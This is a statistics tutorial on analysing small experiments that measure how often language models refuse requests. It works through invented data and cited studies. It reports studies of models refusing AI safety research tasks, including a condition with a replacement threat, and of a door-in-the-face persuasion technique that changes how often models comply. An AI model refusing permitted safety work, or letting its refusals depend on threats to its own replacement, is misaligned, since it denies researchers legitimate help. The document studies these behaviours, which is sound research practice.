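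The software eventually stops at a large number and may print it without a warning. At a log-odds of 20, the standard error for cell A would be about 7,000, so the usual test would show no significant effect in the most extreme cell. The problem also affects other coefficients. If H is the baseline, the coefficient for purpose compares D with H and becomes infinite, even though D has a mix of four refusals and six answers.

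*No for Some, Yes for Others*, a study of prompts that ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, probably contains a real example. Qwen2.5-32B refused none of roughly 127,000 prompts, and its regression coefficient is −19.34. Taken literally, that coefficient means its odds of refusal are about 250 million times lower than those of the comparison model, Llama2-13B. The coefficient has no star for statistical significance, whereas the coefficient for Llama3.2-3B, which refused occasionally, is smaller in magnitude (−9.32) and has a star. The study used a regularised regression, which penalises large coefficients, but the penalty must have been very weak.

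*Firth's correction*, which David Firth proposed in 1993, adds a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. The software maximises

log-likelihood + ½ log |*I*(β)|,

where *I*(β) is the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The information about a cell falls towards zero as its predicted rate approaches 0% or 100%, so the penalty pulls the rate back. In a model with one coefficient per cell, the correction has the same result as adding half a refusal and half an answer to each cell. Cell A then has 10.5 refusals in 11 replies, a log-odds of 3.04. The main objection is that the correction pulls rates towards 50%. If a model never refused in any of eight cells of ten, the corrected estimate would still be 4.5% in each, and dividing the same replies among more cells would raise it.

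*Exact logistic regression* extends the reasoning of Fisher's test to several factors. It keeps certain totals fixed and counts the ways the refusals could have fallen among the cells. For A against B, the exact interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.77 to infinity. The infinite upper limit is appropriate because ten refusals in ten replies cannot rule out an extremely large effect. Critics object that exact intervals are wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues explain the extra width by citing Patricia Altham's 1969 result that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis that starts with one imaginary refusal in one cell and one imaginary answer in the other. Exact methods also become slow with many variables, and sometimes the fixed totals allow only one arrangement, which leaves nothing to test.

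A *weak prior* is a Bayesian assumption that extremely large coefficients are unlikely. For example, the researcher might assume before seeing the data that a cell's log-odds is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5. The best estimate for cell A is then about 3.0, or a refusal rate of 95%. With a standard deviation of 10, the estimate is 5.2, or 99.5%. Critics of Bayesian methods object to this dependence on the prior, which is strongest in separated cells because the data place no upper limit on the estimate. The researcher should report the results under at least two priors.

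Firth's correction or a weak prior is the practical choice for most small experiments, with the raw count reported beside the estimate. Deleting the extreme cell is the worst option because it discards the clearest result.

### Tests that treat the item as the unit

Now suppose each cell contains one reply to each of the same ten items, so that each item has four safety replies and four general ones. Subtracting the number of general refusals from the number of safety refusals gives one difference per item, for instance 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 2 out of 4, or 50 percentage points. The logistic model above treats all 80 replies as independent, so it now needs a term or correction for the item.

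The *cluster bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling:

1. Draw ten items at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and keep all the replies to each item drawn.
2. Calculate the average effect in this new sample.
3. Repeat thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Jordan used this method with 10,000 repetitions, and the software by Chandrahas includes it. Its weakness is that a small set of items varies too little to represent the requests the researcher could have written. With five items, the bootstrap interval is typically about 37% narrower than the interval from a *t* distribution. With ten it is about 18% narrower, and with 60 only 3%. For the ten differences above, the bootstrap interval runs from roughly 33 to 67 points and the *t* interval from 29 to 71. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions,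 and Bowyer and colleagues found that it performed poorly in small samples.

The *sign-flip test* is the permutation test described earlier for templates, applied to items. It tries every combination of signs for the items' differences and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Only items with a nonzero difference contribute, because reversing the sign of a zero changes nothing. If *k* items change and all move in the same direction, only two of the 2^*k* sign combinations, the original and its opposite, are as extreme as the observed one. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2^(1−*k*).

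| Items that change | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.004 |

At least six items must change for the p-value to fall below 0.05. In the example, nine items change, all in the same direction, so the p-value is 0.004.

In Jordan's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 22 of 600 direct requests and none of 600 that followed a harmless warm-up question. All 22 answers came from four of the 60 items, so the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.125, the lowest it can produce when only four items change. A test that treated the conversations as independent would give a p-value below one in a million. The warm-up almost certainly mattered for some of those four items, but four are too few to show that it would matter for others.

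This limit is better seen as a property of the data than as a defect of the test, because an interval that looks precise with four changing items depends on assumptions about untested items. However, the test can mislead when the average effect is zero but a few items have large effects in one direction, because the differences are then not symmetrical around zero.

### Hierarchical models and the dispute over normal approximations

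A hierarchical model keeps every reply in the analysis and estimates how much the items vary. For item *i*, a simple version is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *u*ᵢ + (β₁ + *v*ᵢ) × safety.

The coefficient β₁ is the typical effect of a safety purpose. The term *u*ᵢ allows some items to attract more refusals than others, and *v*ᵢ allows the effect of purpose to differ between items. Both come from distributions whose spread the model estimates. Leaving out *v*ᵢ is a common mistake. It forces the effect of purpose to be the same for every item on the log-odds scale, and the resulting interval can be as misleading as one from a model that ignores items altogether.

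The model also moves extreme estimates towards the average, which is called *partial pooling*. Roughly,

pooled rate = overall rate + *w* × (observed rate − overall rate),

where *w* is the share of the variation between groups that is real and not noise. For the eight cells above, *w* is about 0.85. If the model contained no factor terms, cell A would move from 100% to about 92% and cell H from 0% to about 6%. If it contained the three main effects, each cell would move towards the rate that those effects predict.

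Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to evaluations. They argue that partial pooling gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation, whereas averaging the replies first and running a t-test discards information about where the variation comes from. They acknowledge that the researcher has to choose priors and check that the fitting procedure converged. The documentation recommends using the software only after exploring the data and understanding the candidate model.

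A hierarchical model cannot make up for having too few items. With five items, the data provide very little information about how much the effect varies across items, so the prior on that variation largely determines the width of the interval. A researcher can therefore get a narrow interval by choosing a prior that makes large variation unlikely.

Bowyer and colleagues make a broader argument against normal approximations in small evaluations. Their simulated data sets contained between 3 and 100 observations. In a simulation with questions grouped by task, both ordinary and clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Among the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model with a term for the groups gave the right coverage. They do not give a sample size above which the approximation is safe, because that size depends on the evaluation.

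The main simulations favour the Bayesian intervals, because the true values came from the same distributions that the analysis used as its priors, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tested mismatched priors, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. Their comparison is about small samples, so it doesn't contradict Miller, who recommends normal approximations for evaluations with many questions. An experimenter with 60 items can average each item's replies and follow Miller, but one with cells of ten independent replies should follow Bowyer and colleagues.

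*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses non-Bayesian methods, though it notes that one of its recommendations for intervals favours the Bayesian approach. It argues that reporting no uncertainty is a much greater risk than choosing the less suitable approach. For a small refusal experiment, a sensible check is to run one method of each kind. If they lead to different conclusions, the data are too weak to settle the question.

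### Seven effects and seven chances to be wrong

Three factors produce seven effects: three main effects, three two-way interactions, and one three-way interaction. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

*Holm's correction* keeps this probability at 5% or less. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, the researcher treats it and all the larger ones as not significant. The table shows the results of applying the correction to the data from the start of this section, with effects in percentage points. Its p-values use the standard error that would apply if all eight cells had the same refusal rate, so they do not correspond exactly to the intervals.

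| Effect | Estimate | P-value | Holm threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 50 points | Below 0.0001 | 0.0071 | Yes |
| Autonomy | 25 points | 0.024 | 0.0083 | No |
| Affected model | 20 points | 0.07 | 0.01 | No |
| Purpose × autonomy | 20 points | 0.37 | 0.0125 | No |
| Purpose × affected model | 10 points | 0.65 | 0.0167 | No |
| All three | 20 points | 0.65 | 0.025 | No |
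| Affected model × autonomy | 0 points | 1.00 | 0.05 | No |

The correction must cover every comparison the researcher made, including any that the paper leaves out. Chandrahas illustrates this with nine language models ranked by their scores on a general-knowledge test. The ranking has eight gaps between neighbours but implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps were not significant. Jordan also corrected for nine models, which raised the p-value for the door-in-the-face effect on Opus 4.8 from 0.004 to 0.012. All seven effects that had been significant remained so.

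Correcting for many tests reduces power, so it is better to name one *primary contrast* before collecting the data. The researcher can test that contrast at 0.05 without correction and apply Holm's method to the rest. If autonomy had been the primary contrast here, its p-value of 0.024 would have been significant. The same p-value supports a weaker claim if the researcher picks autonomy from the seven contrasts afterwards. A dated plan lets readers check whether the contrast was chosen in advance.

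Luettgau and colleagues state that a single hierarchical model needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons. That is reasonable when the model pools the effects, because pooling shrinks the estimates most likely to be flukes. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of whether evaluations can end early, pooled its results in this way. But if the seven factor effects have separate, very weak priors, the estimates hardly shrink and the risk of a false positive remains.

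Another mistake is to infer an interaction from two separate tests. When the purpose is safety, working alone raises refusals from 10 to 17 out of 20 (Fisher's test, p = 0.04). When the purpose is general, it raises them from 2 to 5 out of 20 (p = 0.41). These results do not show that working alone matters only for safety work, because the two effects are 35 and 15 points, and the 20-point difference between them has an interval from about −15 to +55.

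### What a claim of no effect requires

The estimated interaction between autonomy and the affected model is exactly zero in this data set. Its interval runs from −41 to +41 points, so the data are compatible with a very large interaction in either direction. A high p-value or an estimate near zero is not evidence that an effect is absent.

An *equivalence test* can provide that evidence. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as ±10 points, within which a difference would not matter, and then tests whether the data rule out both a difference above +10 and one below −10. They do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each side is tested separately at the 5% level.

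If the true difference is zero, the number of replies per side for 80% power is

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin².

At a refusal rate of 40% and a margin of 0.1, this gives about 410 replies per side. The value 1.645 sets the 5% level for each test, and 1.282 limits the chance of failing to 10% on each side. The running example would need about 103 replies in each of its eight cells. A margin of ±5 points would require about 1,650 per side. If the true difference were 5 points instead of zero, showing that it lies within ±10 points would take about 1,190 per side.

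With 40 replies per side, the 90% interval extends about 18 points either way, so even identical observed refusal rates could not support a claim of equivalence within 10 points. That claim would require at least about 130 replies per side and almost equal observed rates. These numbers assume independent replies.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest a looser rule, which infers equivalence when the intervals for two estimates overlap fully. Two cells with three refusals in ten each would count as equivalent because their intervals are identical, although their true rates could differ by about 36 percentage points. Their rule for finding a difference, which requires that the intervals not overlap at all, is stricter than necessary. Two equally precise estimates must differ by 3.9 standard errors to satisfy it, although a difference of 2.8 would be significant. In both cases it is better to calculate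 the interval for the difference itself.

### How one study divided refusals among its factors

*No for Some, Yes for Others* examined which factor matters most in harmless classification tasks. It tested 16 open models with 15 personas, three tasks and nine wordings. Testing every combination would have taken too many runs, so the researchers paired each text with about ten random combinations of persona and wording, then ran every model on those prompts.

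When the outcome is either refusal or an answer, their measure of a factor's importance is the average distance between the refusal rate at each of its levels and the overall rate, rescaled. The choice of model ranked highest, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

Average refusal rates were 1.4% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% for rating politeness and 14.7% for rating offensiveness. On average, a task's rate differs from the overall rate by about 5 percentage points, and a model's by about 9. Much of this variation comes from two old models, Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. Without them, the average differences fall to about 2 points for tasks and 3 for models. A different set of models and tasks could therefore change the ranking.

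The study's logistic regression is harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that wording had a relatively weak effect, but seven of the eight wording coefficients are larger in magnitude than all but two of the persona coefficients. Much of the contradiction comes from the baselines. Each wording is compared with the first one, which happened to produce the most refusals, so all the others look very different from it. The standard deviation of the levels around their own average avoids this problem. It is about 0.8 for personas and 0.7 for wordings, so personas varied only slightly more.

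Some of the published rates are also inconsistent. Llama2-13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts overall but only 74% of those that left it free not to answer, which the paper describes as the prompts models refuse most. An overall rate cannot exceed the highest rate among its parts, so the two figures may come from different subsets. A table of counts for each combination would have shown whether they do.

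### Wording that matches the evidence

A sentence about a result should include the effect size, its interval and the requests it applies to. The table gives examples for the single-request version of the invented data.

| Result | Supported wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: 50 points | "For this request, a safety purpose raised refusals by 50 points (95% interval 31 to 69)." | "The model refuses safety research." |
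| Autonomy: 25 points, not significant after correction | "Refusals were 25 points higher when the model worked alone. This was one of seven comparisons and needs a new test." | "Working alone makes the model refuse." |
| Affected model × autonomy: 0 points | "The experiment was too small to measure this interaction." | "The two factors do not interact." |
| Cell A: 10 refusals in 10 | "The model refused all ten times, so its refusal rate for this prompt is probably above 69%." | "The model always refuses this prompt." |

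The last figure is the lower limit of the exact interval.

### A checklist for judging a paper

1. Does the paper name its main comparison, and is there a dated plan showing that the researchers chose it before seeing the results?
2. Does it print the prompts, and do the versions differ only in the factor?
3. Does it give the number of refusals and replies in every cell, with partial answers, provider blocks and failures listed separately? Do the totals and averages agree?
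4. How many distinct items and templates are there? Miller recommends printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions.
5. Do the tests and intervals account for items? If the paper uses a sign-flip test, how many items changed?
6. Are any intervals impossible, such as one with zero width or one that extends below 0%?
7. Does a regression contain a coefficient of 10 or more, or an enormous standard error? If so, look for a cell with only refusals or only answers, and check how the researchers dealt with it.
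8. How many comparisons did the researchers make, counting every model, subgroup and scoring rule? Did they correct for all of them?
9. If the paper claims an interaction, did the researchers test the difference between the two effects directly?
10. If it claims no effect, is the whole interval within a margin that the researchers justified?
11. If the analysis is Bayesian, can a reader repeat it? *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) advises researchers to describe the full model and justify the priors. They should also give the fitting settings, as *Knowing When to Stop* does with its number of simulation runs, draws and random seed.
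12. Does the abstract make the same claim as the results, for the same models and the same kind of request?

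## When a factor may be left out of the analysis

A researcher who varies three factors may want to report the effect of only one. In the running example, that would mean comparing the 40 safety replies with the 40 general ones and leaving autonomy and the affected model out of the analysis. Whether this is sound or a serious error depends mainly on how the researcher distributed those other factors between the two purposes.

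Even in a well-designed experiment, the effect of one factor is not exactly defined until the researcher specifies the levels of the others. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands for factorial trials*, explain this for medical trials that test two treatments at once. "The effect of treatment A" could mean its effect when nobody takes treatment B, when everybody takes it, or when patients take it as they would in ordinary practice. These effects can differ. In the running example, the effect of a safety purpose is 30 points with a user present, 40 without one and 35 on average.

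### Four ways to leave a factor out

| What the researcher did with autonomy | What the estimate for purpose means |
|---|---|
| Held it constant, for example by always including a user | The effect of purpose with a user present |
| Varied it in the same proportions for both purposes | The average of the effects with and without a user, in those proportions |
| Varied it in different proportions | The effect of purpose mixed with part of the effect of autonomy |
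| Dropped it after seeing the results | The same as in one of the rows above, but with a higher risk of a false positive than the p-value suggests |

A factor held constant can be left out of the analysis because it never varied. The paper only needs to state the factor's level and limit its conclusions to that level.

The last row of the table is about the timing of the decision. Suppose purpose has no effect, and the researcher tests it separately with and without a user, then pools the two sets of replies and tests again if neither result is significant. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance of at least one false positive across the three tests is about 11%. The pooled estimate may be good, but readers cannot interpret its p-value in the usual way, because the researcher would have reported something else if an earlier test had been significant.

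### How imbalance changes the estimate

Suppose a model refuses 20% of general requests when a user is present, and that a safety purpose adds 20 percentage points to the refusal rate and the absence of a user adds 30. The model then refuses 40% of safety requests with a user present, 50% of general requests without one, and 70% of safety requests without one.

If the model works alone in half the replies for each purpose, the pooled refusal rates are 35% for general requests and 55% for safety requests. The gap is 20 points, so leaving autonomy out gives the right answer. Now suppose the model works alone in 20% of the general replies and 80% of the safety replies:

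- General: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26%
- Safety: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 70 = 64%

The gap is now 38 points, nearly twice the true effect of purpose. When the two effects simply add, as they do here,

pooled gap = effect of purpose + effect of autonomy × difference in the share of replies without a user.

That is 20 + 30 × 0.6, or 38. If the researcher had reversed the shares, the rates would have been 44% and 46%, and the measured effect of purpose would have been only 2 percentage points. As with any confounding, collecting more replies in the same proportions would not reduce the error.

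If all four combinations contain replies, the researcher can correct the estimate by calculating the effect of purpose separately with and without a user, then averaging the two results with stated weights. Equal weights give 20 points again. With 40 replies for each purpose, the 95% interval extends about 26 points either side of the estimate, compared with 20 in a balanced design, because two of the four combinations have only eight replies each.

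Random assignment balances a factor on average, but not exactly in every experiment. If software flips a coin for each reply to decide whether a user is present, and there are 40 replies for each purpose, the share of replies with a user typically differs between purposes by about 11 points. This moves the estimate for purpose by about 3 points in this example, which the ordinary confidence interval already allows for. With exact balance, leaving autonomy out of the analysis makes the interval slightly too wide (21 points either side instead of 20). For differences in percentage points, Kahan and colleagues likewise describe the result of leaving out a balanced factor as a loss of efficiency.

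A balanced plan can also become unbalanced during the run, for example when the researcher excludes replies that reach a time limit. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, recommend stating whether an average uses the planned proportions or the final ones. Their advice is meant for medical trials that stop assigning one treatment early, but it suits refusal experiments too.

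Unequal shares belong in the estimate in one situation, when they match actual use. Suppose a company in practice runs 80% of its safety tasks and 20% of its general tasks without a user. The 38-point gap then correctly describes how much more often the company will encounter refusals in safety work than in general work. This resembles the "ordinary practice" estimand in the 2022 paper, which allows the use of treatment B to depend on treatment A. The gap is useful for planning, but it is not the effect of changing only the purpose.

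### Why balance does not protect the odds ratio

The table uses the same refusal rates as before, with equal numbers of replies in all four combinations.

| Autonomy | General | Safety | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a user | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.67 |
| Alone | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 2.33 |
| Both, pooled | 35% | 55% | 20 points | 2.27 |

The pooled odds ratio is lower than both of the odds ratios it combines, so it cannot be any kind of average of them. Confounding does not explain this, because the model works alone equally often for both purposes.

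The order of averaging and subtracting doesn't affect the difference in percentage points. The researcher gets 20 points whether they subtract within each level of autonomy and then average the results, or average first and then subtract. Odds don't have this property, because averaging the rates and then converting to odds gives a different result from averaging the odds directly.

On the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses, refusal rates of 20% and 50% average to 33.3%, and rates of 40% and 70% average to 55.5%. The odds ratio between those two averages is 2.49, which lies between 2.33 and 2.67. Pooling the replies instead averages the percentages, giving 35% and 55%. Both are closer to 50% than the log-odds averages are, so the odds ratio between them is smaller.

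Statisticians call a measure *collapsible* if pooling the groups always gives a weighted average of the effects within them. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* classes the risk difference and the risk ratio (one rate divided by the other) as collapsible and the odds ratio as non-collapsible. Here the risk ratios are 2.0 and 1.4 within the two levels and 1.57 when pooled.

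Even when the odds ratio is the same in every group, it can be different for the groups combined. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* gives an invented drug trial in which the odds ratio is exactly 3 for men and 3 for women, but 2.83 for everyone together. According to *Making apples from oranges*, adding a variable that predicts the outcome changes the odds ratio even in an ideal randomised trial, however large. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, also calls it well established that adjustment can change an odds ratio when there is no confounding.

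The pooled odds ratio also depends on the mix of levels of the omitted factor. In an example from the 2022 paper by Kahan and colleagues, treatment A has an odds ratio of 0.50 both with and without treatment B. The pooled value is 0.56 if half the patients take B, and the same calculation gives 0.53 if a fifth do. Two refusal experiments could therefore produce different odds ratios for the same effect of purpose because one used more prompts without a user.

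The change can be much larger when the omitted factors have strong effects. In the 80 invented replies from the section on analysing small cells, the odds ratio for purpose was about 16 in the logistic model with all three factors. It falls to 9.8 when purpose is the only factor in the model, although the difference in refusal rates is 50 percentage points in both cases. The other factors did not confound the result, because the design was perfectly balanced, but a reader who saw only the odds ratios might conclude that they had.

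A researcher who leaves a factor out should therefore report effects in percentage points. If the researcher needs an odds ratio, it is safer to keep a term for the factor in the regression, even if they draw no conclusion about it.

### When an average hides opposite effects

Balance ensures that a pooled estimate is a correct average, but that average can describe the individual effects poorly. In Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment, every model received the same requests equally often, so the models were balanced. The plain average over the nine models was about +4.6 points, but the effects ranged from +36.5 points on Claude Opus 5 to −23.0 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only the effect on GPT-5 mini was close to the average.

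The sign of the average depends on how the researcher chose the models. Five of the nine came from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI and Google. If each company counts equally instead of each model, the average is about −0.8 points. Both averages are correct, but neither shows what the technique does to a particular model. Jordan reports the models separately and concludes that the technique has no general effect across them. The effect was larger on Opus 5 than on Gemini 3.1 Pro for 50 of the 60 requests and smaller for only one, so a few odd requests do not explain the contrast between the two models.

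An average can hide the effect of request type in the same way. In a further test with six models, Jordan compared requests for a judgement or an explanation with requests for usable material, such as instructions or code. The technique raised compliance by 20.5 points for judgements and explanations and lowered it by 11.7 points for usable material. A collection with equal numbers of both types would show an average effect of about 4 points, and one with 36% judgements and explanations would show no effect. Jordan treats this test as evidence only about the direction of the effects, because it used one reply per request and condition and pooled the models.

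A confidence interval measures only the precision of the average effect, so even when it is narrow, the effect may run in opposite directions at different levels of the omitted factor. Readers therefore need the results at each level.

### The dispute over leaving out interactions

Economists have argued about a closely related choice. A *long model* includes every interaction between the factors, and a *short model* leaves them out. For two factors, the long model is

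refusal rate = β₀ + β₁ × safety + β₂ × alone + β₃ × safety × alone,

where "safety" and "alone" are 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. Here β₁ is the effect of a safety purpose when a user is present, and β₃ is the interaction. Without the last term, the coefficient for safety in a balanced experiment becomes β₁ + β₃/2, which is the average effect over the two levels of autonomy. In the running example it rises from 30 points to 35. A researcher who leaves autonomy out altogether gets the same 35 points.

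The short model estimates the effect of purpose more precisely. With 80 replies and two factors, the standard error is about 11 points in the short model and 15.5 in the long one, because the long model's β₁ uses only the replies with a user present. If the interaction is zero, both models estimate the same effect, but the long model would need twice as many replies to match the short model's precision.

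Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) warn in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* that this gain in power depends on the interactions being zero, and that the short model, which omits them, otherwise leads to incorrect inferences. They examined 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017, 19 of which used the short model. When they added the interactions, more than half of the results in those 19 papers lost significance.

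That figure shows how much published conclusions depended on the choice of model, but it does not prove that so many were wrong. Results lose significance in the long model partly because its standard errors are larger. If a two-factor experiment has 80% power in the short model and there is no interaction, it has only about 51% power in the long model. More than a third of the significant results from such experiments would then disappear, even though the short model was correct.

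Muralidharan and colleagues also reject testing the interaction first and leaving it out if it is not significant. Suppose a safety purpose has no effect with a user present but adds 30 points when the language model works alone. Small experiments have little power to detect interactions, so with 80 replies the test will miss this one about 72% of the time. The researcher then switches to the short model, which omits the interaction and gives an average estimate of 15 points. The true effect with a user present is zero, but a researcher who uses this two-step procedure to estimate it will find a significant effect about 22% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

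A researcher can defend the short model when the average effect is the quantity of interest. Fifteen points, for example, is the correct answer for a company that runs half of its tasks without a user. The defence is stronger when the omitted factor is a nuisance, such as the choice between several paraphrases. The researcher used several in order to average over them, and does not need to know the effect of purpose under each one.

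This reply usually fails in medicine because, as the 2025 guidance points out, an average over patients who do and don't receive treatment B rarely reflects how doctors use the treatments. Half the patients in a trial may take B only because the researchers assigned it to them. In a prompt experiment, an equal split between the model working alone and working with a user can be just as artificial.

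In both papers, Kahan and colleagues nevertheless recommend pooling for the main analysis when the aim is to test two treatments efficiently in one trial. As safeguards, they recommend reporting the estimated interaction with its confidence interval and repeating the analysis by comparing individual groups, which does not assume that the interaction is zero. In a refusal experiment with ten replies per cell, both checks will be imprecise, so they can detect a very large interaction but cannot rule out a moderate one.

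Much of the disagreement disappears once the researcher states which effect they want to estimate. In a balanced experiment, the short model, which omits the interaction, correctly estimates a factor's average effect over a stated mix of the other factor's levels, even if an interaction exists. It correctly estimates the effect at one of those levels only if the interaction is zero. Testing for an interaction before deciding whether to pool is a bad choice for either purpose, because the test result determines which quantity the paper reports.

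### Conditions for leaving a factor out

An omission is justified if the experiment meets all six of these conditions.

1. **The researcher balanced or randomised the factor.** Its levels should appear in the same proportions at every level of the factor under study, and exclusions should not have upset those proportions.

2. **The researcher planned the omission.** A dated plan should name the factors that will have no terms in the analysis. The 2025 guidance asks researchers to report whether they chose their approach in advance or because of the estimated interaction.

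3. **The paper states the mix of levels, and the mix is relevant.** "Averaged equally over prompts with and without a user" is clear enough. The researcher should also explain why readers would want that average. Medical papers seldom make the target effect so explicit. Kahan and colleagues found no good published example for the guidance and had to adapt two.

4. **The paper makes no claim about the omitted factor or its interactions.** It cannot say that autonomy did not matter or that the effect of purpose was the same with and without a user. Such claims need their own analysis, and a claim of no effect needs an equivalence test.

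5. **The measure of uncertainty respects the design.** If the same requests appear in several combinations, the analysis must still treat the request as the unit. The effect should be in percentage points, for the reasons given above.

6. **The paper publishes the counts at every level.** Readers can then look for opposite effects or calculate an average with a different mix. In the running example, someone who expects a user to be present in 90% of tasks can combine the effects of 30 and 40 points into an average of 31.

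The 2025 guidance similarly requires reporting the outcomes in each treatment group. It notes that this may be impractical in a trial with six two-level factors, which has 64 groups. That is a weak excuse for a refusal experiment, because a 64-row file is easy to publish with the paper.

### Three cases

Suppose a researcher writes 40 requests, each in a safety version and a general version. Four templates supply the surrounding text for ten requests each, and both versions of a request use the same template. The plan names purpose as the only comparison and defines the result as an average over the four templates. The researcher calculates one difference per request, limits the conclusion to these templates, and publishes the refusals for each purpose under each template. The analysis needs no term for the template, and readers can see whether any template produced the opposite result.

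The UK AI Security Institute's study averages refusal rates with and without a replacement threat over several research motivations and activities. The two safety groups differ only in the threat, so the mix of motivations and activities was probably balanced, and the averages may be sound. But even if the averages don't differ, the threat could raise refusals for some motivations and lower them for others.

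That possibility is realistic. Souly and colleagues plot refusal rates for each motivation and activity and find variation without a clear pattern. Letting the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 reason before replying lowered refusals overall, but it was associated with more refusals for some motivations and fewer for others. The researchers could repair the omission without collecting new data by publishing the numbers of refusals and conversations for each motivation and activity, with and without the threat, and an interval for the average difference that treats the scenario as the unit of analysis.

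A researcher runs 40 general prompts, all with a user present, and 40 safety prompts, half with a user and half without. The paper compares the two purposes and leaves out autonomy because each safety cell has only 20 replies. At the refusal rates used earlier in this section, the model refuses 20% of the general prompts and 55% of the safety prompts. The omission is unjustified because autonomy accounts for 15 points of this 35-point gap. No general prompt ran without a user, so the researcher must either collect the missing replies or compare only the prompts that had a user, which gives the correct gap of 20 points for that setting.

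### "The cells were too small to analyse"

The researcher in the last case is right that 20 replies in each safety cell are too few to measure the effect of autonomy with any precision, and the paper rightly draws no conclusion about it. But comparing the purposes without a term for autonomy amounts to assuming that autonomy contributed nothing to the gap, and small cells don't justify that assumption.

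Suppose the model had refused 14 of the 20 safety prompts without a user and 9 of the 20 with one. Half of this 25-point difference, or 12.5 points, would contribute to the gap between safety and general prompts. A researcher might ignore autonomy because Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.20, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +55 points, so the true contribution to the gap could be anywhere from about −2 to +27 points.

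With a balanced design, the researcher would not need to know the effect of autonomy. The error in the pooled gap is that effect multiplied by the difference in shares, so when the shares are equal the error is zero, however large the effect. Balancing a factor is therefore most important when the experiment is too small to measure it. Here the researcher could have balanced autonomy without any extra replies by running 20 of the 40 general prompts without a user.
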